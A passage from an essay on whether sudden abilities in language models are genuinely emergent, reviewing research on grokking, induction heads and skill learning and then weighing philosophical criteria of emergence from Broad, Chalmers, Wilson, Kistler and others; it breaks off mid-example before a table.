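Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

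For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the sums it was shown. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which showed that the circuit was forming even though the ordinary loss on both seen and unseen sums stayed flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers and only then began to succeed on unseen sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised solution as noise that drowned out the general one until the memorised answers were gone.

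A gradual process inside the network produced the sudden change in test results. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay, which constantly shrinks the network's weights during training, drove this process. Both solutions got the training sums right, but the circuit used smaller weights, so weight decay favoured it.

The explanation of the timing is less secure than that of the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other technique that discourages memorisation, yet Power and colleagues' network grokked in a million-step run without weight decay. Something else must have favoured the general solution there, possibly random noise in training, which Power and colleagues found also helps.

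Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, offer a more general explanation based on the overall size of the weights. A network can fit its training data with a wide range of large weights, but it does well on new data only within a narrower range. If its weights start too large, it memorises quickly and then takes a long time to reach the narrower range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. Being able to switch the delay on and off is good evidence that they had found at least one of its causes. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics, so the delay isn't peculiar to neural networks.

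The explanation is weakest at predicting when the jump will happen. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to calculate this in advance, and they could use their two measures only after finding the five frequencies in the finished network. Other operations may need other measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a measure of how few frequencies dominate tracks progress well for addition, but that multiplication needs a different one.

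### Induction heads

Modular arithmetic is far from what language models normally do. Induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, also occur in models trained on ordinary text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers throughout training.

An attention head is a part of an attention layer that selects earlier tokens and copies some of their information. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head gives each token information about the token before it. The later head, called the induction head, can then find a token that followed the current one earlier in the text and make it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs", the circuit raises the probability of "Dursley". This works for any pair of tokens, including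 random ones that never occurred together in training.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 units of loss between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the models began to make the mistakes one would expect from such heads. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at predicting the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs", as earlier in the text.

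Two experiments support the idea that induction heads cause the sudden jump in in-context learning. One-layer transformers normally never show the jump, and they form no induction heads because the circuit needs two layers. Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could also use information about the preceding token. One-layer models then showed the jump, as they should if induction heads cause it. Deeper models showed it earlier, which also fits that explanation. In the second experiment, the researchers removed individual heads from small, already trained models. In models that had only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning.

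*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports similar results for small transformers trained on an artificial task, where accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction circuits formed. Cutting the direct link from the first layer's heads to the output lowered the fully trained model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, those heads had contributed directly to the predictions, so one mechanism had replaced another.

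The work on induction heads comes closest of the language-model results in this section to explaining an ability in all three ways. Researchers know how the circuit works in small models, they correctly predicted the effect of a change in model design, and *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* later supplied a formula for the timing. The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no results from removing heads in large models and as few as 15 saved versions of each one, so they could only show that the heads and the ability appeared at about the same time. They mention that a common cause, such as the layers first learning to work together, could explain the shared timing.

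Induction heads alone also can't explain GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition. They form within the first 1 or 2% of a large model's training, and the resulting gain in Olsson and colleagues' measure is about the same for models of very different sizes. The GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters presumably had them too but still got most of the sums wrong.

### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied grammar in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Some attention heads in a trained BERT specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a noun and its adjective. The researchers trained the model with three random seeds and measured how well its attention matched the grammatical structure of sentences.

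In each run, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of the drop, the model's attention to grammatically related words rose sharply. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at BLiMP, a test of whether it prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. These jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

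To test whether the attention pattern caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues trained models with a penalty on attending to grammatically related words. Neither the pattern nor the BLiMP score jumped clearly in these models. After 100,000 steps they scored 67% on BLiMP, against 74% for normal models and 50% for guessing. But the penalty also made the models worse at predicting words in general, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with grammar. Rewarding the attention pattern did not raise the BLiMP score, and across random seeds, models with a stronger pattern were not better at grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical abilities depend on the pattern, but that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of them.

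This explains why the improvement in grammar follows the change in attention. It doesn't explain why attention changes around step 20,000, or how the model gets from linking the right words to preferring the right sentence. Someone who already knows what to look for can use the spike in attention to predict the improvement a few thousand steps ahead.

### Learning skills one by one

Other researchers have tried to explain jumps in general, without analyzing any particular circuit. Their models address when a jump happens but not how the ability works.

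In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) start from the contrast between loss, which falls smoothly, and abilities, which appear suddenly. They suppose that a model learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. A model with the first *n* skills still does badly on the tokens that need the others. If the *k*-th most useful skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), the avoidable loss on those tokens is roughly proportional to *n*^(−α). If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's size *N*, and loss falls as *N*^(−α), which is the familiar scaling law.

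In the simple case where α = 1, doubling the number of skills halves the avoidable loss. Learning the hundredth skill reduces the remaining avoidable loss by only about 1%, even if the model goes from complete failure to complete success on the tokens that need it. The total loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial data set of 500 tasks, some much more common than others. In each task, a network had to say whether the number of 1s at three particular positions in a string of 100 digits was odd or even. As the networks grew or saw more data, the total loss fell smoothly, while individual tasks switched from unlearned to learned, roughly from most to least common.

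Real language models fit this picture less well. Michaud and colleagues compared the predictions of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, and admit that it might be simpler to assume that learning is gradual. They also grouped tokens by which weights the smallest model seemed to use for them, to test whether the group sizes followed the expected pattern. The expected exponent was −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The test could hardly have failed, because exponents this close correspond to very different values of α, 0.08 and 0.24.

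If the model is right, one could forecast when an ability will appear from how often it helps to predict text. For three-digit addition, the forecast would require knowing how often that skill improves predictions of web text, compared with all the other skills a model could learn. This is hard to measure before identifying the skill inside a model.

### Needing several skills at once

An ability may also appear suddenly because it needs several skills together. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small image generators to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training data contained only four of the eight combinations. A small blue triangle differed from every training example in at least two respects, and the generator became able to draw one rather suddenly, around the fortieth pass through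 the data. It had learned about shape and size much earlier, but it had still needed to learn to change the colour.

Okawa and colleagues illustrate the general idea with a formula. Suppose a network learns each basic skill with probability *p* per training step, independently of the others, and never forgets it. After *t* steps it has a given skill with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*, and it has all *n* skills with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.01, a task that needs ten skills lags far behind one that needs a single skill:

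| Training steps | Chance of having one skill | Chance of having all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic resembles the *p*^*L* formula for answers of several tokens, with skills in place of tokens. It is open to a similar objection, because Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities of the right shape, colour and size, and progress looked smooth when they added the three instead. But a network that can't do one necessary step of a task can't do the task, so here the multiplication describes the network as well as the scoring. The experiment used tiny image generators, and they warn against transferring the results directly to large models.

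In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) derive how a language model's ability to combine skills improves with scale. They assume that understanding a piece of text requires a random selection of skills, and they take as given the scaling law, by which a tenfold increase in model size and data roughly halves the avoidable loss. Their central result is that a model scaled up tenfold is about as good at pairs of skills as the original model was at single skills. After another tenfold increase, it is about that good at groups of four.

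If we join the texts in pairs and count a pair as a failure when the model misunderstands either text, the failure rate at most doubles. The larger model fails half as often on single texts, so it fails on pairs no more often than the smaller model fails on single texts. Each pair of texts uses twice as many skills as a single text, and these can be grouped into as many skill pairs as a single text has skills. The calculation for single skills therefore applies unchanged to skill pairs.

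The theory shows how a model could learn to handle combinations of skills it never saw in training. With 10,000 skills there are over 400 trillion possible groups of four, far too many for any training text to cover. But the theory predicts steady improvement, which Arora and Goyal call "slow emergence", rather than a jump. It also doesn't explain how a network combines skills, because its conclusions are all derived from the falling loss.

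### The order in which skills appear

Both ideas about combinations suggest that a model should learn the parts of a task before the whole. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this on language models trained on ordinary text. They used 53 simple tasks, such as making a noun plural or translating a word, and 38 tasks that combine them, such as translating a word and writing it in capitals. They tested models from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about twenty versions of each model saved during training.

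Models with different sizes and training data learned the tasks in similar orders. A task counted as learned once a model got 80% of the answers exactly right. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders, and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying first, and learned multi-step arithmetic and complex reasoning late.

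The result depends on how "learned" is defined. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached half, or 80%, of its own best score, the average correlation dropped to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They argue that a fixed threshold is better because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. That's reasonable, but some tasks are harder than others, and a fixed threshold would produce a similar order in all models for that reason alone.

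The evidence that models learn the parts of a combined task before the whole is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. In the other 22 (29%), contrary to the expected order, it appeared before one part (19 cases) or both (3 cases). A model may sometimes reach the combined answer directly. Liu and colleagues cite Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), who found that language models solve some combined tasks step by step and others directly.

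Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how performance on a combined task develops over training. For each task, they averaged the model's activations at the point where it begins its answer. Tasks with similar activations tended to have similar learning curves. They left out one combined task and reconstructed its curve from those of the other tasks, giving more weight to similar ones. The average R², which here measures how well the shape of the reconstructed curve matches the actual one, ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models.

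This is impressive evidence that the activations reflect how a model learns, but it isn't a forecast, because the method reconstructs each point of the missing curve from the other tasks' scores at the same moment in training. It also uses activations only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so some version of the model must already be able to do the task.

### Large models

It isn't obvious that large language models should grok, meaning that they learn to get new examples right long after they get the training examples right. They typically see each piece of text only once or a few times, and Arora and Goyal note that the models' loss on new text ends up almost the same as on the training text, so the overall loss leaves little room for such a delay. But the delay may not be essential. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, it disappeared, and the loss on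 seen and unseen sums dropped sharply at the same time. A circuit could form in a large model in the same way and produce a sudden ability without any visible period of memorisation.

Work on ordinary pretraining is consistent with this. According to Liu and colleagues, Kangaslahti and colleagues showed in 2025 that sudden breakthroughs are common during training but hard to see in the average loss. In the same year, van der Wal and colleagues released 50 more training runs of Pythia models and found similar phases of learning across random seeds and model sizes. These results describe when models learn but don't identify the circuits responsible.

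Finding the circuits is much harder in large models. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to find the single circuit that a one-layer network used for a single task. Larger models use more and bigger circuits for harder tasks, and researchers rarely know in advance which mathematical description will make those circuits simple.

None of this work explains GPT-3's three-digit addition. A full explanation would identify the circuit that does addition in the largest model, show what the 13-billion-parameter model had instead, and derive the difference from their training. The small networks show that a sudden ability can be fully explained by weights and training, so suddenness alone is no reason to think GPT-3's addition can't be. But some abilities of large models may not have an explanation as short as the one for the small networks, which needs only five frequencies on a circle.

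## What would make a property genuinely new?

A whole can have a property that none of its parts has without that property being genuinely new. Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, gives the example of a person who weighs 70 kg. None of her parts weighs 70 kg, but her weight is only the total of what the parts weigh. So the fact that GPT-3 can add, while no single parameter in it can, is not enough to make addition a new property.

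In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers adds file cabinets, decks of cards and XOR gates to the list of things that would pass. An XOR gate is a small circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Engineers can build one from simpler gates that can't do this individually, and the wiring makes it obvious how the combination works. The output is also the last digit of the binary sum of the two inputs, so with one more gate to work out the carry, the circuit can add 1 and 1. Nobody thinks this requires a new fundamental property.

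One way to exclude weight is to ask whether the arrangement of the parts matters. William Wimsatt, whose proposal Kistler discusses, calls a property aggregative if it doesn't depend on how the parts interact, stays the same when they are swapped or regrouped, and changes only in amount when some are added or removed. The mass of a heap of stones is aggregative, but the stability of a stone arch isn't, because the arch collapses when someone takes out a single stone. GPT-3's ability to add isn't aggregative either, since the model would write gibberish if its weights were shuffled. But builders can explain why arches stand up, so a property that depends on arrangement can still follow from the parts and how they fit together.

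### Deduction from the parts

Clocks also depend on the arrangement of their parts, and C. D. Broad wanted a criterion that excludes them. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), he considers wholes made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R. A property that all such wholes share is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how A, B and C behave alone and in other arrangements.

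Broad had to include the other arrangements because knowledge of isolated parts is never enough to predict how a whole will behave. Suppose two taps each fill a tank at a known rate. It doesn't follow logically that together they will fill it at the sum of those rates. If they draw on the same pipe, for example, each may run more slowly when the other is open. To predict the result, one also needs a law of composition, which states how the behaviour of the parts combines. People learn such laws by observing wholes, so whether a property is new depends on which wholes they need to have observed to predict it.

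Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how one will run from its design and from what springs, wheels and pendulums do in other machines. Broad thought chemists couldn't predict the properties of silver chloride this way. As far as he knew, no general law gave the properties of every compound from those of its elements, and studying other compounds of silver and of chlorine didn't help either. Chemists had to examine silver chloride itself, and what they learned applied only to other samples of it. Broad therefore called the law connecting its properties to those of silver and chlorine "unique and ultimate".

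Broad calls a law trans-ordinal if it connects one level of nature with the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts these laws with intra-ordinal ones, which hold within a single level. A trans-ordinal law allows predictions like any other law, but it does not follow from any more general law. Broad imagined an archangel with perfect mathematical skill who could see the structure of atoms but still could not predict the properties of silver chloride without having observed a sample.

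In *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), the book that contains the chapter, Broad grants that accepting such laws means giving up the unity and tidiness that people find beautiful in the opposite view. In the most extreme version of that view, there is one kind of matter, one elementary law and one law of composition.

Quantum mechanics, developed at about the time Broad's book appeared, undermined his chemical examples. Kistler works through the simplest case, the molecule H₂⁺, in which two protons share one electron. Its energy has terms for the electron's motion, the electron's attraction to each proton, and the repulsion between the protons. Terms of the same form apply to other systems of charged particles. Solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, with these terms shows that the energy is lowest when the protons are a particular distance apart.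 Moving them closer together or further apart takes energy, so the molecule holds together. Its stability therefore follows from laws that also apply to many other systems.

Kistler concludes that Broad's criterion makes emergence relative to the science of the day, so that the properties of silver chloride were emergent in 1925 and later stopped being so. This seems a little unfair, because Broad's condition concerns what follows from complete knowledge, which chemists in 1925 didn't have. Later chemistry showed that Broad had picked a bad example. Kistler discusses this reading, which he takes from Brian McLaughlin, and worries that there may be no positive reason to think that anything satisfies the criterion. That is a problem for people who believe in emergent properties, but not a flaw in the criterion. Because the criterion assumes complete knowledge, a failed attempt to deduce a property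 is weak evidence that it is emergent.

Kistler's other objection is that Broad's criterion, taken strictly, would make every property of every whole emergent. Facts about table salt and hydrogen chloride never logically entail anything about silver chloride, because a new compound could always be an exception. Broad's clock example suggests a better reading, on which we may deduce a whole's properties using any general law that also holds for other kinds of whole.

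Read this way, the criterion groups GPT-3's addition with the clocks. A unit in the largest model works exactly like a unit in the smallest, which could hardly add at all. The law of composition is also the same, since each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Someone who had studied only the small model could therefore take the large model's weights and calculate its answers. Each token requires about one multiplication per weight, so at one per second a token would take roughly 5,500 years, but Broad asks only what is possible in theory. For addition to be emergent, there would have to be a basic trans-ordinal law that networks with a certain arrangement of weights give correct sums, regardless of the results of the multiplications.

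A believer in emergence could fairly insist that the calculation Broad has in mind be done in separate steps, on paper or on a machine that never holds the whole network. Running the same weights on a second computer is not quite that calculation, because the second computer would be another whole of the same kind and would have any emergent property the first has.

### Consciousness and behaviour

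Chalmers calls a higher-level phenomenon strongly emergent only if truths about it don't follow from low-level truths even in principle. This criterion is harder to satisfy than Broad's. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers imagines a being of unlimited intelligence that knows where every particle is at every time, not just how particles behave in simpler wholes. He thinks that if this being also knew all the facts about consciousness, it could deduce everything else, including the facts of chemistry, biology and economics.

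Even a property with a basic law of its own might then fail to be strongly emergent. Suppose that a special law steered GPT-3's activations towards correct sums whenever the weights were in a certain arrangement. A complete record of the activations would include the law's effects, so anyone could deduce from the record that the model adds. But someone who started with only the weights, the prompt and the ordinary rules for units would get the wrong result. Chalmers recognises this as a separate kind of emergence, also radical, in which the arrangement of the whole changes what the parts do. He finds the idea coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it. He thinks the most interesting candidate comes from interpretations of quantum mechanics in which measuring a system changes it according to a special law.

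Chalmers separates emergent behaviour from emergent qualities, and he believes there is exactly one emergent quality, consciousness. A being is conscious if there is something it feels like to be that being. He gives two reasons to think consciousness doesn't follow from physical facts. A colour-blind scientist could know every physical fact about brains and still be unable to deduce what seeing red is like. And one can coherently describe a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness. If both claims are right, the physical facts don't settle whether anyone is conscious, and a theory needs additional basic laws to get from brain states to experiences. These laws still guarantee that in our world, physically identical brains have the same experiences.

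Broad had similarly distinguished qualities from behaviour. He claimed to have settled the question for qualities such as red and hot, arguing that their appearance needs laws that mechanics cannot supply. He did not expect to reach a conclusive answer about behaviour, including chemical reactions and the behaviour of living things.

Kistler replies to arguments like Chalmers's that people discover laws of nature by observation, not logic, so they can always imagine the laws being different, even if the laws are necessary. That would explain why the link between brains and experiences seems mysterious, and in principle the mystery would be no greater than in chemistry. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of reply works, but their disagreement matters little for addition, where Chalmers's two arguments fail for a simpler reason.

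A scientist who knew all of GPT-3's weights and how its units work, but had never seen it answer a sum, could calculate each of its answers and compare it with the correct one. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so if the prompt format is fixed and the model always picks the most likely token, she could in principle calculate its exact score on all of them. Watching the model would teach her nothing more about how well it adds. It would also be contradictory for a duplicate of GPT-3 to print the same tokens in response to every prompt but get nearly all the sums wrong, because getting the sums right consists in printing those tokens.

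An ability is something a model does, so a model's outputs determine its abilities. Chalmers holds that what a system does never determines what it is like to be that system, and this is his whole reason for thinking consciousness strongly emergent. In notes from 1990 attached to *Varieties of Emergence*, he lists the "cognitive" behaviour of neural networks among the things that one can deduce from the lower level, perhaps with great difficulty. He also lists the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which simple rules produce complicated moving patterns.

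None of this rules out a special law governing GPT-3's activations, but thought experiments give no reason to believe in one. To support such a law, one would need to find outputs that differ from what the weights and the ordinary rules imply.

### Is understanding more than getting the answer right?

Some people will feel this misses what was surprising about large models. A pocket calculator adds perfectly, and hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers. Perhaps understanding a sum means working it out the right way, or knowing what the numbers stand for, or consciously seeing why the answer must be correct. A count of right answers doesn't directly measure any of these.

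The objection is right that the same answers can come about in very different ways. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorised the sums in its training data and later computed them, getting them right both times. Anyone who takes reasoning to mean working out an answer can say that the network reasoned about those sums only in the later phase. Its score on them would not have revealed the change, but the researchers could find it because it lay entirely in the weights. Reasoning in this sense therefore involves more than performance without requiring any property beyond the base.

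If understanding depends on a connection to the world, such as having learned number words from people who use them to count things, two identical models with different histories might differ in what they understand. The weights and hardware would then be too narrow a base to determine what a model understands, and we would have to include the training data and the people who wrote it. Kistler treats dependence on surroundings this way, drawing the boundary of the system more widely. This wider base may still fully determine what the model understands.

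If understanding requires conscious experience, and Chalmers is right about consciousness, a complete description of a model's weights, activations and training would not settle whether it understands anything. He allows that other phenomena might be strongly emergent because they depend on consciousness, and understanding could be one of them. This is a serious argument for a new fundamental property, and discoveries about circuits cannot refute it, because they explain only what a system does.

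That argument is about consciousness, though, rather than an ability such as addition. GPT-3's high score in three-digit addition is evidence that the largest model could add, but it isn't much evidence about whether the model was conscious. Consciousness would help explain the score only if it influenced the answers. Some philosophers think that consciousness has no effects at all, a view called epiphenomenalism. If they are right, the model would have scored just as well without it. If consciousness is a further property with its own effects, some of the model's outputs should differ from those its base would produce without it. Anyone who claims this needs to explain what the new property can do that the base cannot.

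### Powers that the base lacks

Wilson bases her account of emergence on causal powers. A causal power, in her neutral sense, is a contribution that having a feature makes to what a thing can bring about. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass. In both strong and weak emergence, a higher-level feature depends on a base feature that is present at the same time. The higher-level feature is strongly emergent if it has at least one power that the base feature lacks, and weakly emergent if it has only some of the base feature's powers and no others.

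Wilson uses "base feature" to mean a feature of the whole arrangement of parts. So it doesn't matter that no single weight can do addition, because the comparison is with all the weights as they are actually arranged.

Wilson's example is thirst, which makes a person reach for a glass of water. Thirst is strongly emergent if it can cause the reaching and the underlying brain state can't, or can do so only by way of the thirst. It is weakly emergent if the brain state can also cause the reaching but has other powers that thirst lacks, such as, perhaps, producing a certain image on a brain scanner. If the brain state had been slightly different, the image would have changed, but the person would still have been thirsty and reached for the glass. A weakly emergent feature therefore has its own set of powers, all of which its base also has. Wilson developed the two definitions in response to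 Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, that a higher-level cause is redundant if its base is already sufficient for the effect.

The ability to add looks weakly emergent by these definitions. GPT-3's weights and activations can produce correct sums, give each wrong answer its exact probability, and heat a chip by a certain amount. The ability to add has only the first of these powers. To be strongly emergent, it would have to produce at least one answer that the weights, activations and hardware together could not.

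McLaughlin (2024), in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, notes that on these definitions nothing can be both weakly and strongly emergent from the same base, because strong emergence requires a power that the base lacks and weak emergence excludes any such power. His more important criticism is that the definition of weak emergence doesn't rule out new fundamental laws. Pain might have only powers that the underlying brain state also has, yet a basic law of nature might still be needed to explain why that brain state comes with pain. McLaughlin would therefore also require that the link between feature and base hold because of physical laws and conditions. A language model's ability to add meets this stricter condition, because once the base has fixed the outputs, ordinary arithmetic determines whether they are correct, and no further law is needed to connect the ability to its base.

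McLaughlin also doubts that strong emergence occurs anywhere. A new power to affect matter would require a force that only complex arrangements of particles can exert. In quantum field theory, fields influence each other only at single points in space and time. A force that depended directly on a whole arrangement would therefore refute the theory, whereas a new kind of particle would only extend it. Experiments very strongly support the theory under the conditions found on Earth, including those inside brains. Wilson, as McLaughlin quotes her, thinks it is an open question whether such forces exist, and that future experiments could decide it. McLaughlin has the better case for now, and it applies to computer chips at least as well as to brains, since engineers design chips around known physics.

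O'Connor and Wong proposed a different account of strong emergence in 2005. Wilson quotes them as saying that an emergent feature gives an object causal capacities that "go beyond the summation of capacities" coming directly from its microstructure. The feature is a basic property of the composite object, not a combination of its parts' properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, O'Connor and Wong hold that the parts together cause this property over time, and only when organised in the right way.

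For Broad, by contrast, a trans-ordinal law ties the property to the state of the parts at the same moment. If the parts had to cause the property first, a newly assembled object might briefly lack it. Kistler objects to causal accounts of this type, and in particular to a comparison between the mind and a spider's web, because a web can outlast the spider that made it, whereas a mental state ends as soon as the brain activity behind it ends. The objection isn't decisive, because some causes have to keep acting for their effects to last, as a stove has to stay on to keep a pot of water boiling.

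If O'Connor and Wong's account applied to GPT-3, the model's organised units would cause an additional property of the whole network, which would then help to select the tokens. Next-token probabilities calculated from everything the units contribute, given how they are connected, would therefore differ from those the model actually produced. Defenders of new powers would still have to answer the collapse problem, the objection that the supposedly new power was always a hidden disposition of the parts.

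### New laws that follow from old ones

Kistler wants a concept of emergence that is compatible with the success of quantum chemistry. He counts a property as new if it has new causal powers that correspond to new laws. These laws need not be basic and may follow from the laws that govern the parts and their interactions, so emergent properties always have a reductive explanation in principle.

Kistler's full definition has two main conditions. The law of composition must be non-linear, which means roughly that the result isn't the sum of what each part would contribute separately. The property must also differ from the properties of the parts in kind, not just in amount. His example is the ability of a gas to condense into a liquid. Compressing a gas eventually makes it condense if it is below a critical temperature, but only makes it steadily denser if it is above. A slight change in the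 average energy of the molecules can take the gas across that temperature, and so change whether it can condense.

The second condition, about kind, is necessary because non-linearity is common. A solid has slightly less mass than its atoms would have separately, since they lose energy when they bind. Without this condition, even weight would be emergent.

The ability to add may well be new in Kistler's sense. The small network for modular addition multiplies the cosines and sines of its two inputs. Its law of composition is non-linear, because adding up separate contributions from each input can't produce such products. It is less clear whether the result also differs in kind. It seems to, since the network as a whole follows a rule of arithmetic that no single unit follows, but a higher score on a test is a difference in amount.

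Kistler calls such properties strongly emergent, but they are weakly emergent as Chalmers and Wilson use the term, because their laws follow from more basic ones. A theory can recognise them without treating any of them as primitive. If GPT-3's addition is new by Kistler's criterion, it deserves a place in a good description of the model, and it could still have a complete reductive explanation.

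### What someone would have to observe

Prosser's *Emergent Causation* (2012) describes an imaginary world in which experiments would reveal strong emergence. Every atom is black until it crosses a certain boundary, where it turns red or blue with equal probability. Two atoms that have passed close to each other become entangled, and when they cross the boundary together, one always turns red and the other blue. Someone who recorded the atoms one at a time would find half red and half blue, whether or not the atoms were entangled. The difference appears only when pairs are compared, because ordinary pairs match in colour half the time and entangled pairs never do. Prosser stipulates that the rule for entangled pairs is a fundamental law, which is consistent with the rules for single atoms but doesn't follow from them.

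A machine that adds could behave in a similar way. Suppose it chooses each digit of a two-digit answer at random, and its weights give each digit a 50% chance of being right, independently of the other. It should then get both digits right in a quarter of its answers. But suppose it actually gets both right in half its answers and both wrong in the rest. Each digit is still right 50% of the time, so tests of single digits would look normal, but something would be making the two digits right or wrong together. Engineers would suspect a faulty random number generator, and they would almost certainly be right. If they could rule out every such fault, they would have evidence for a power that the known parts and rules don't supply.

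The criteria can give different verdicts on the same theory. *Lonergan's Oddly Strong Theory of Emergence* illustrates this with the philosopher Bernard Lonergan, on whose account chemical facts are deducible in principle from physical ones, yet chemical features have powers of their own. The paper classifies this as weak emergence by the test of deducibility and as strong emergence by the test of powers. It also reports Wilson's view that a failure of deduction is necessary for strong emergence but not sufficient. It therefore matters which criterion someone has in mind when they say that an ability is new:

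| Criterion | GPT-3's three-digit addition would be new if | Would it need a primitive property or law? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | its answers differed from those calculated with rules that also hold in other networks, and only networks of this kind revealed the rule they do follow | Yes |
| Chalmers | a complete record of its weights, activations and outputs left open whether it adds correctly, which is impossible for an ability defined by performance | Yes |
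| Wilson, strong emergence | it gave an answer that the weights, activations and hardware together had no power to produce | Yes |
| O'Connor and Wong | its answers reflected a further property of the whole, caused by the organised units, beyond their combined contributions | Yes |
| Kistler | its units combined non-linearly and the whole followed a rule different in kind from theirs | No |

Nobody has checked GPT-3's calculations one multiplication at a time for a discrepancy. The main reason not to expect one is that a chip multiplies two numbers the same way whichever network they belong to. If the chip's arithmetic changed when the network as a whole was able to add, engineers could detect the change by checking single multiplications. Rounding differences between chips would suggest a new power only if they systematically made correct sums more likely and no hardware or software fault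 could explain why.

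## Do complexity and unpredictability show that an ability is irreducible?

Havlík argues for emergence from the complexity of neural networks, so his case doesn't depend on finding any discrepancy in their arithmetic. It comes down to six steps:

1. Neural networks are nonlinear, meaning that a unit's output isn't simply proportional to its inputs. They have to be, because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single one.
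2. They are extremely sensitive. Changing one initial weight by about 10^(−10) can affect the trained network as much as replacing all the initial weights.
3. No analytical method leads from the behaviour of each neuron to the abilities of the whole model, or from the abilities back to the neurons.
4. This is true in principle, so a more detailed account of the mechanism wouldn't change it.
5. If none of the interacting parts has a property, and nobody can deduce it from how the parts behave, then it is a genuinely emergent property of the whole.
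6. The abilities of language models are therefore genuinely emergent.

Havlík similarly claims that nobody can work out from the training data what a model will learn, or trace an ability back to the data it came from.

He grants that a trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, and compares networks to the weather, which follows fixed laws but magnifies small differences. He also calls emergence a natural process with nothing mystical about it. But he describes emergent phenomena as a "new order of existence" with special laws of its own, which sounds much more like strong emergence.

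### Scale, loss and prompts

Havlík thinks that machine learning researchers have defined emergence by its symptoms. He challenges Wei and colleagues' definition by imagining that engineers had only ever built models large enough to have all the abilities in question. Nobody would have seen a small model fail, so no ability would count as emergent, even though the abilities and their causes would be the same. He adds that phase transitions such as freezing depend on quantities like temperature, not on the number of particles.

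He is also dissatisfied with explanations that appeal to a threshold in the training loss or treat the abilities as only in-context learning. He says that instructions, solved examples and the question are all just patterns of activation at the level of neurons, so the answer is due to the network as a whole. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the examples alone produce the answer. But researchers can still find out what the examples contribute by removing them from the prompt.

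The thought experiment about large models is useful because it shows that emergence in the scaling sense depends on which other models exist. It also weakens some of Havlík's evidence. He cites grokking, the delayed jump in performance on unseen examples, as a reason to take sudden changes seriously. But if the shape of a performance curve doesn't matter, a sudden jump isn't evidence for emergence. His case then depends on the claim that nobody can derive abilities from neurons.

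### Neurons with and without their connections

Whether that claim is true depends on what one is allowed to know about the neurons. Take a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, which are each 0 or 1. Unit A adds them up. Unit B adds them up and subtracts 1. Both units pass on their result if it is positive and otherwise pass on 0. The table shows what the network computes if its output is A − 2B, and what it computes if someone changes the weight on B from −2 to −1:

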